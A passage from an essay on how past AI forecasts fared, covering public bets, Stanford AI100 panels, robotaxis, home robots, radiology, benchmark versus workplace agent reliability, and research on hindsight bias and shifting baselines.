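Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%. The first change seems easier to justify. AI went from solving a few Olympiad problems in early 2022 to silver in 2024 and gold in 2025, which is much faster than Christiano expected but isn't obviously a leap. Someone who believes in smooth progress can say that progress was smooth but faster than he thought. The outcome of the bet showed that Christiano had underestimated AI in mathematics, but it couldn't settle how AI will progress from here.

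### Money on the table

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University with a long record of winning public bets, gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm, and it got a D. He then bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, at even odds, that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029.

GPT-4 came out in March and got an A on the same midterm. Caplan tried it on a newer exam, in case the first had been in the training data, and it got another A. He graded both exams himself, so the results can't be attributed to a judge who favored AI. He conceded the argument without waiting for the other exams, writing that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades but that "GPT-4 is the wolf". The A's came about two months into the six years he had allowed.

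Predictions about AI are often hard to judge. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years an image generator would be able to follow complicated instructions, such as a request for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. It had to get every detail right in at least one of ten attempts, for three out of five prompts. Alexander announced after only three months that he had won. Readers objected, and staff at a data-labelling company looked at the pictures and agreed with them, so he withdrew the claim. In 2025 Branwen, the agreed judge, ruled that a newer OpenAI model had won Alexander the bet. Alexander was right about the technology but declared success too early, and other enthusiasts may make the same mistake when they grade their own predictions.

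At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet, still open, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turning mathematical proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check. They also include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel.

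Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses the bet, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he loses. Brundage therefore needs to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair to him, and he wins only if AI fails no more than two of the tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must complete every other task, including writing biographies with no made-up facts. The mathematical task already looks achievable, given Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A person could be very optimistic about AI and still prefer Marcus's side at those odds.

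### What the AI100 panels expected

Bets attract people with strong opinions. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford University, offers something closer to the considered view of the profession. Every five years it asks a panel of experts to assess the field. A panel of 17 people from academia and industry wrote *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). They began work in the autumn of 2020 and published in September 2021, by which time they had had more than a year to think about GPT-3.

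In its report, the AI100 panel praised the fluency of language models, mentioned that they can write computer code and saw great potential in chat. It also wrote that they lack deep understanding of the texts they process, "fundamentally limiting their utility in many sensitive applications". The panel disagreed with Branwen about general-purpose methods such as deep learning. It wrote that these methods were running into limits of computing power, data and brittleness, that researchers were starting to go back to specialised components, and that the recent dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end".

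The next panel, 12 members chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, reported on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists its conclusions. The main one about technology is that scaling drove the chief advances of the past five years. The panel also concludes that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that another five years at this pace should surprise us just as much.

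| Subject | 2021 panel | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Large general-purpose models | Running into limits; their dominance may be ending | Drove the chief advances since 2021, and now short of data and computing power |
| Mathematics | Machines had not yet made independent discoveries | AI is already transforming the field |
| The economy | Small effects so far, compared with expectations | Huge investment, but AI "is not yet paying its way" |

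The 2021 panel mostly described its own time, and much of that description was accurate. It was right that computers had not made independent mathematical discoveries, which is not a prediction that they never would. Its sentence about deep learning was a prediction, and it was wrong, though hedged with the word "may". The panel also expected AI to stay very far from human abilities unless it became more closely tied to the physical world. The later success of systems trained mostly on text is evidence against that, but the panel gave no date or test for its prediction.

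The new panel says that mathematics, software and the creative industries were believed to be beyond AI's reach. It's unclear who believed this about software. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to write simple Python by 2024, and the 2021 panel knew that machines already could. Experts who are surprised by progress can easily remember past expectations as more sceptical than they were.

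Both panels also report that scaling is reaching its limits. The first panel was premature, which is a reason for some caution about the second, although the second can point to a specific shortage of good new data and the current cost of frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says the new panel expects further progress to come instead from cleverer algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning. The 2021 report did not describe this alternative nearly as well.

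The panels agree about the economy more than one would guess from the technology. According to Constantin, the 2026 report finds no sign of AI's effects in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Kokotajlo's essay had combined capable assistants with unchanged economic growth, which both enthusiasts and sceptics tend to find awkward.

### The predictions people remember

Anyone can now make a good case that AI progress has exceeded expectations, or that it has fallen short of them, by choosing which people to cite. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used to think that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and Planned Obsolescence quotes him describing the recent progress as a kind of terror. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told the US Senate in 2023 that the progress had surprised him and many others. On the other side are the people who promised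 driverless cars everywhere by 2020. People repeat these stories because they are striking, and rarely mention predictions that were about right or wild predictions by unknown bloggers that were wrong.

Some forecasters would look impressive by luck alone. If 200 people had each published ten yes-or-no predictions in 2021, all decided by coin toss, about 11 of them would have got at least eight right, and those 11 would be the ones we read in 2026. Kokotajlo's claims were far more specific than coin tosses, so luck is a poor explanation of his essay as a whole, but it could account for some of the hits. His admirers and colleagues also choose which hits to mention. The *AI 2027* website credits the essay with foreseeing step-by-step reasoning, the shift to running models for longer, chip export controls and $100 million training runs, but omits its prediction that hype would fade.

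Bets help because both sides commit to a prediction beforehand, but a list of settled bets has the same bias as an early scoring of the 2016 survey. A sceptic can lose at any time before the deadline but can't win until it arrives. Caplan publicly conceded his bet in 2023, while Marcus can't win his until the end of 2027.

It is fairer to judge forecasters on the predictions they make after a first success has made them known, because the public is then watching and failures can't be quietly dropped. Branwen's 2022 forecasts had mixed results by his own grading. Kokotajlo's earlier essay had mostly underestimated the pace of technology. He followed it with *AI 2027*, and by his own grading, progress has been slower than that forecast.

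## Where progress fell short of expectations

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) notes that it had none when the year ended. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, had publicly dismissed the forecast, as had the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Brooks has kept dated records of other people's predictions as well as his own, and they are some of the best evidence against a general rule that people underestimate AI.

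### Driverless cars

In March 2017 Brooks saved a list of about 20 forecasts about driverless cars by industry executives. Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that 18 of them had come due by the end of 2025, some as much as seven years earlier, and that none had come true. He fixed the list before anyone knew the results, so he could not have picked the failures afterwards. But the executives had products to sell, so the list is weaker evidence of what researchers without a stake believed.

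In 2020 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, ran the most advanced self-driving taxi service, in a suburb of Phoenix. It opened the service to the public that October, with nobody in the driver's seat but with staff watching remotely, and aimed to provide 100 rides a week by the end of the year. In December, Uber handed its self-driving division and $400 million in cash to another company.

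By the end of 2025 Waymo was operating in five metropolitan areas and planned to add five more cities in 2026. Its fleet that August was an estimated 1,836 cars. Amazon's Zoox served small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's service in Austin had started with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. General Motors had closed its robotaxi service, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

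Waymo's cars still need human help. A remote worker can tell a stuck car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked the streets. The robotaxi companies don't publish how often their cars request help.

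Passengers in San Francisco can therefore get much of what the industry promised, but it arrived several years late and is available in few other places. Part of the shortfall comes from the time it takes to expand a fleet, regardless of the software. Brooks describes the 38% annual growth in SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches over eight years as very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, a fleet of 1,836 cars would take about 20 years to reach a million. Even if it doubled every year, it would take nine. Musk planned to avoid this wait with a software update that would turn customers' existing cars into taxis, but the software held Tesla back.

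### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He gave most of them as "no earlier than" a certain year.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo expects to be in ten |
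| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo has run something very similar in San Francisco since about 2024 |
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term memory, in general use | 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic, though several chatbots now keep notes between conversations |
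| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* is Brooks's latest edition, in which he settled seven more predictions in the summer of 2026, before their dates arrived. For the prediction about 50 cities, he relaxed his standard to count cars with remote helpers, but still judged that Waymo couldn't go from ten cities to 50 in 2027. That leaves 19 predictions open, five of which he doesn't expect to come true before 2050.

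Brooks's record is good, but the wording of his predictions helps him. A "no earlier than" prediction can be wrong only by being too pessimistic, because it is still right if the event happens much later or never. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every robot on the list would have done equally well so far. So Brooks's predictions are better evidence that the companies expected too much than that he knew how long things would take. He himself says he was a little too optimistic overall.

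He is more reluctant to admit that a prediction was too pessimistic. He grants that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he had predicted for 2032, and it arrived eight years early. He doesn't count this as a miss because people intervene remotely, but it is one if the cars are considered driverless despite that help.

His largest miss was on language. In January 2021 he classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities" and predicted that 2020 would not stand out from the years around it. He now concedes that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, having thought it might be a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, and that he was lucky with the date. Expecting less than everyone else had made him one of the best forecasters of robotics, but it served him badly on language, where he dismissed the system that preceded ChatGPT.

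### Robots in the home

Robots have fallen short of expectations on chores other than folding laundry, which respondents to the 2016 survey expected by 2022. In 2019 a car manufacturer and a robot company released a video of a humanoid robot climbing out of a van and leaving a parcel on a doorstep. Seven years later, Brooks thinks the field is not much closer to making such deliveries in practice. He knows of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps in it.

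He complains that at the start of 2026, makers of humanoid robots were using remote human operators for live demonstrations of handling objects, and planned to have them control robots in customers' homes too. Batteries lasted minutes, and a robot that fell over needed a person to pick it up. The dancing and somersaults in the videos are real, but the robots have rehearsed those exact movements for those exact floors.

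Brooks has a commercial interest in this question, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. But some people who build humanoids agree with him. He cites a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which the founder of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Another chief executive still predicted that his robots would be in 10% of American homes, or about 13 million, by 2030. Marcus predicted that home humanoids in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product", and Brooks's summer review supports that prediction.

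The software is improving quickly. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google's newest model scored 87% on a test of reasoning about physical space. The model also taught a four-legged robot with an arm to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away drink cans, after building a simulation of the bin to practise on. A home robot would have to use a different bin in every kitchen, usually without practising first. Robots that do one simple job have succeeded for years, and iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

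### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Ten years after Hinton's advice, radiologists are in demand. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in September 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year. Radiologists' average income had risen to $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, and radiology was one of the best-paid jobs in medicine.

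His view of what AI would do with images was much closer to the truth. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening in The Lancet in January 2026. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan, which is the usual method. With AI, a program scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most of the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

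The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it can't show that AI alone would do better. Even if AI would, Hinton's advice doesn't follow, because interpreting images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time on it. As a rough illustration, cutting the time spent on interpretation by 44% would save 16% of their total time, and a 19% increase in workload would use up the saving. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

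### High scores and a normal economy

Hinton's mistake was to infer the fate of a job from one task, and someone in 2020 could easily have made the same mistake about the whole economy. If they had been told that by 2026 machines would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, prove famous theorems and write most of the code at leading technology companies, they might well have expected mass unemployment or an economic boom.

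Test scores are a fair guide to which people can do a job, because almost everyone who passes a law exam can also remember last week's meeting and ask a question when the instructions are unclear. Examiners take these abilities for granted and don't test them, so a machine can pass without them.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. People in 2020 therefore already had a warning that good test results might not make AI useful. Ho (2025) raised the same puzzle in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* The best systems could do hour-long tasks about half the time, yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour.

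Unreliable help can also be worth very little. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking a machine's attempt takes 45 minutes. If the machine succeeds 23% of the time, delegating the task and redoing the failures takes slightly longer on average than doing it by hand. At 46%, delegating saves about a fifth of the time. Large improvements in the success rate can therefore have no economic effect at first and a modest one later.

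The economic effects so far are small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". HRD America reported unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026, with hiring stalled and 6,000 fewer jobs than the month before. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI since May 2023, or a little over 0.1% of American jobs. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs connected with data centers were 319,000 above trend, so AI may have created more jobs than companies say it has removed.

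Hardly anyone in 2020 published a dated forecast of a large economic effect by 2026, though, and both Kokotajlo, in his 2021 essay, and most of the forecasters on Todd's panel expected no such effect by then. Many people find it natural to infer from high test scores that AI will transform the economy. That inference failed, but few had written it down.

The lag may turn out to be short. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. These complete projects are much closer to a job than an exam is. But each comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so the agent doesn't have to find out what the client wants or deal with colleagues.

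### Hours on the benchmark, minutes at work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that AI agents do much worse at real work than on tests, even inside AI companies. He compares METR's time horizons with the companies' records of how agents perform on tasks from their own researchers. Agents reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. The projection in the scenario *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100.

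OpenAI has published two sets of such records. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) found that agents were succeeding more often at every length of task, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A November 2026 report with the same main title gives the rates at which agents finished tasks without help. The first two rows below come from that report. The last two are a rough extrapolation, which assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task doubles in length.

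| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Two points are too few to show that the line is straight, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the data. Still, the result is close to Naam's 16 minutes, and it suggests why people reach such different conclusions from the same records. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. The task length at 80% success hardly changed in seven months, which fits Naam's claim that reality is falling further behind the forecasts. The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, faster than the seven-month doubling time METR first reported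 for its benchmark.

Naam has already allowed for the objection that researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, or tools that don't work, and that agents shouldn't be blamed for the resulting failures. OpenAI's unadjusted figure is below 16 minutes.

A stronger reply is that METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the particular problem, while a company's own researcher who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would call two hours long could take a researcher at OpenAI 12 minutes. If the factor is a full ten, the gaps shrink from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times, or two doublings at most. Naam accepts the point but argues that it can't explain the whole difference.

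Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Changes in the tasks could also hide some of the improvement, since people who trust an agent more may give it harder work. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

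METR would accept that its tasks are tidier than real work. METR (2026) explains that any task a computer can grade can also be used to train models, so it is hard to build a computer-graded test that doesn't overstate their ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in METR's original study no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. The benchmark is also running out of hard problems, which makes its estimates less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, with a range of five to 66 hours.

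The agents are useful despite their low reliability. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) describes METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought AI's own contribution explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted some of the key evidence, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the increase to higher spending.

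By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The article also reports that the share of changes researchers handed over completely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

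### Does Moravec's paradox explain the pattern?

People expected too much progress on physical tasks and too rapid an adoption of AI in them, and too little progress in language, code and mathematics. High scores also suggested a larger economic effect than has followed. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*: it was fairly easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, which is why they feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly.

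This explanation fits the contrast between proving theorems and folding laundry, and a forecaster who had taken it seriously in 2016 would have predicted a later date for laundry. It fits vision less well. Vision is as ancient as movement, yet machines had largely mastered visual tasks such as classifying photographs before they could hold a conversation. The explanation also cannot account for why agents are good at monitoring a training run and poor at writing serving code, since neither task requires a body.

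A better explanation is that machines learn fastest where there are many examples and an easy way to check the result. The internet supplies huge amounts of text and code, and a computer can check a proof or run a program. But hardly anyone has recorded the forces in carers' hands as they lift a patient, and Brooks argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong data for dexterity.

The two explanations lead to different predictions in some cases. Moravec's account implies that somersaults should be hard for robots because they involve movement, but a robot can practise them millions of times in simulation with a clear measure of success, and robots now do them well. His account also implies that choosing which research idea to pursue should be easy because it is abstract, but it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and experts may disagree even then. OpenAI's researchers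 say that their agents still lack "research taste".

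## Experiments and surveys on how people judge past progress

The missed forecasts about mathematics, robots and revenue don't show that people discount progress once it has happened. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how people judge the past, mostly using topics such as wars, state visits and the weather. Studies involving AI are more recent, and most measure something slightly different from discounting.

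### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes this as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event, and mentions more than 800 papers on it.

The best-known experiments date from 1975 and are described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Fischhoff gave about 370 students at two Israeli universities short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible outcomes, and the students estimated the probability of each. About a fifth of the students were not told the outcome. The others read an extra sentence saying that one of the four had happened. Fischhoff chose that outcome at random, so most of these sentences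 were false.

In one group, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind. In all of them, reporting an outcome raised the average probability that participants gave it. The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

Part of that increase could be reasonable, since learning who won a war tells you something about how strong the two sides were. Fischhoff therefore gave 80 more students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told. Another 94 students had to guess how people who didn't know the ending had answered, and their guesses were also too high, by 8.7 points. Anyone who says in 2026 that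 everybody saw language models coming is likewise guessing what other people expected before the outcome was known.

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) compared people's memories of their forecasts with the forecasts they had recorded. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers asked just over a hundred of them, without warning, to recall their original estimates, and only then asked what they thought had happened.

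For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The bias was much weaker for events they thought hadn't happened. On the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had originally said 50% typically remembered about 73% if they believed the event had happened and about 39% if they believed it hadn't. Ordinary forgetting would make the remembered probabilities less accurate, but it wouldn't raise or lower them depending on what happened later.

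Later work suggests the effect is smaller than these experiments might imply. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. The effect also varied with how familiar people were with the task, so it may differ between students and AI researchers. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study. One in 2021, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, in 2024 and 2025, failed. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.60 means that the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't. The average effect in the 122 studies corresponds to about 64%, and no effect would be 50%.

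Hindsight bias, which people often cite as if it were the same as discounting, distorts people's memory of their forecasts but not their estimate of how much has changed. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave AI a 5% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and she now remembers saying 30%. She will think her forecast was only mildly wrong, but she may still judge accurately how much machines have improved at mathematics, and may think it the most important change of her lifetime.

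People can also exaggerate past scepticism, as the 2026 AI100 panel perhaps did about software, which makes progress look more surprising than it was. Hindsight bias has the opposite effect. We can't tell which error someone has made without the original forecasts.

### How quickly change becomes normal

Shifting baselines are closer to what people usually mean by discounting. The baseline shifts when people compare the present with recent conditions instead of a fixed earlier point, so a large change spread over many years never seems large.

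Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people stop remarking on unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with the temperature that week and over the previous 15 years. Temperatures had moved much further from their 1981 to 1990 averages in some places and seasons than in others, which let the researchers estimate how repeated exposure changed people's reactions.

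People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year, but the effect wore off. After a county had unusually cold weather at the same time of year for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer prompted extra posts. The pattern is consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. In a projection with very high emissions, about a quarter of the years in this century would seem colder than normal by that standard, even as the country became much hotter.

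Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures worsened it, and still did so after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on them. So people no longer considered the cold or heat worth mentioning, but it affected them as much as before. The results for hot weather were less precise, and the main ones cover only humid places.

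The same period may not apply to AI, since there is no particular reason why AI should have the same timescale as the weather. If it did apply, someone in late 2026 would compare today's systems mostly with those of 2022 to 2024, and GPT-3 would have nearly dropped out of the comparison. A count of posts also doesn't measure how much people think has changed, because somebody who no longer posts about a chatbot may still think it's extraordinary.

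A shifting baseline also has a more limited effect than people sometimes suggest. Suppose AI improves by 10 points a year on some scale, and people always compare it with AI from four years earlier. In any given year, they will see a 40-point improvement. In 2026 they will miss 20 of the 60 points gained since 2020, and in 2030 they will miss 60 of the 100. But they will still judge the current pace correctly, and they will notice if progress speeds up.

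The way a change is presented also affects how people judge it. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, recruited 799 people for an experiment about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake used for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a record of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both, measured by its correlation with time.

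People who saw the lake record gave the impact of climate change an average rating of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 among those who saw temperatures, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. They also thought the temperature had changed more than the other group did, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. The difference in perceived impact also appeared in a replication with 440 people, in a version that drew the trend line on the temperature graph, and with real data from lakes.

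A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests why. The data changed at a constant rate, but 73% of those who saw the lake record thought it contained a sudden break, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who saw a break also rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues then built a statistical model that calculates how likely a break is in each year, and its results also showed sharper breaks in the yes-or-no data. Ordinary variation from year to year can hide a slow rise in temperature, but the change looks sudden when a lake that used to freeze most winters stops freezing in most of them.

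Benchmark scores correspond to the temperature record in the experiment, and milestones such as a gold medal or a solved Millennium problem correspond to the record of whether the lake froze. If the result carries over to AI, people who follow milestones should think AI has changed more, and more suddenly, than people who follow scores. That difference wouldn't show that people who follow scores discount progress, because the experiment had no correct rating, and the people who looked at the lake record often saw a break that wasn't there. The lake record also showed a consequence that skaters would care about, which may have raised ratings regardless of the format.

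### Experiments with news about AI

In 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published the study most often cited as evidence of moving goalposts for AI. They called their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from what that term originally meant, which is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which researchers listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of these, such as using logic and language and recognising faces. They considered the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but only slightly more on the first ten. Then about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution"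 or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human.

People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to check other explanations, including that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one of them, merely mentioning that AI was improving produced the effect. The whole series had 5,111 participants.

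The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but readers of the AI article considered logic and language just as essential to being human as the other readers did. They only gave more weight to what machines couldn't do. The study is therefore hard to cite as evidence that people withdraw credit from machines, as in the usual story where critics say chess requires intelligence only until a computer wins at it.

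Santoro and Monin varied whether people had just read or heard about AI, and a few minutes later had them rate what matters to being human. They didn't ask how intelligent AI was or how far it had come. Someone can decide that love matters more than she had thought precisely because she is impressed by AI. A direct test would follow one attribute as it moved from the list of distinctively human attributes to the list of those shared with AI, which they didn't do. Humour would be a good candidate now.

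The wider claims about society are inference. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably already happening on a much larger scale. Santoro and Monin are more cautious in their summary. They collected the data in the months before ChatGPT's release, and they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely might no longer feel threatened by them. *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* reports that people exposed to ChatGPT began to doubt whether even the capacity to feel was unique to the human mind, according to pilyoung. That seems to conflict with the idea that people see feelings as what makes humans distinctive when machines get good at thinking.

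*Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint about art, comes closer to showing that people change their standards. It found that people writing in Reddit art forums and in reviews on the website Artnet gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI after ChatGPT was released. In a separate experiment, one group rated a sculpture made by AI before rating one made by a person, and another group rated only human work. The first group put more weight on criteria that apply less to AI.

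The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between years, which has other possible explanations. For example, image generators became popular in the same year as ChatGPT, and different people may have joined the forums. Both parts concern how people judge human art. A critic who has started to care more about the sculptor's life story has changed her standard, but she may still have an accurate view of what image generators can do.

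Experiments with labels have the same limitation. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it, partly because they found it less authentic. *Defending humankind*, a 2023 paper on visual art, found that people considered the same picture less creative when it carried an AI label, and that the difference was larger among people who believe only humans can be creative.

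These large, careful studies measure prejudice against AI's work, or a preference for human work, depending on one's view, but not how people judge improvement. Suppose readers would rate a machine's poem from 2020 a 3 and one from 2026 a 7, and an AI label lowers each rating by one point. The readers would still see a four-point improvement. The label would make progress look smaller only if it lowered the better poem's rating more, and to test that, experimenters would have to vary the age of the model as well as the label.

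### What researchers and users say about the pace

AI Impacts has asked researchers whether progress in their field was faster in the first or second half of their career. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 survey, 65% said the second half, 11% said the first and 24% said the two were about equal. *Thousand Authors*, a set of course slides on the 2023 survey, reports that a majority again chose the second half and about a quarter saw no difference.

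Most researchers say that their field has sped up, but this doesn't rule out discounting. They have good reason to say so. A researcher who started in 2008 would have reached the midpoint of her career in 2012, the year of AlexNet, just as deep learning took off. But people who had forgotten how hard the earlier advances were would give the same answer, because forgetting them makes the second half look faster by comparison. The question asks which half was faster, not how much changed, so it can't distinguish real acceleration from forgetting.

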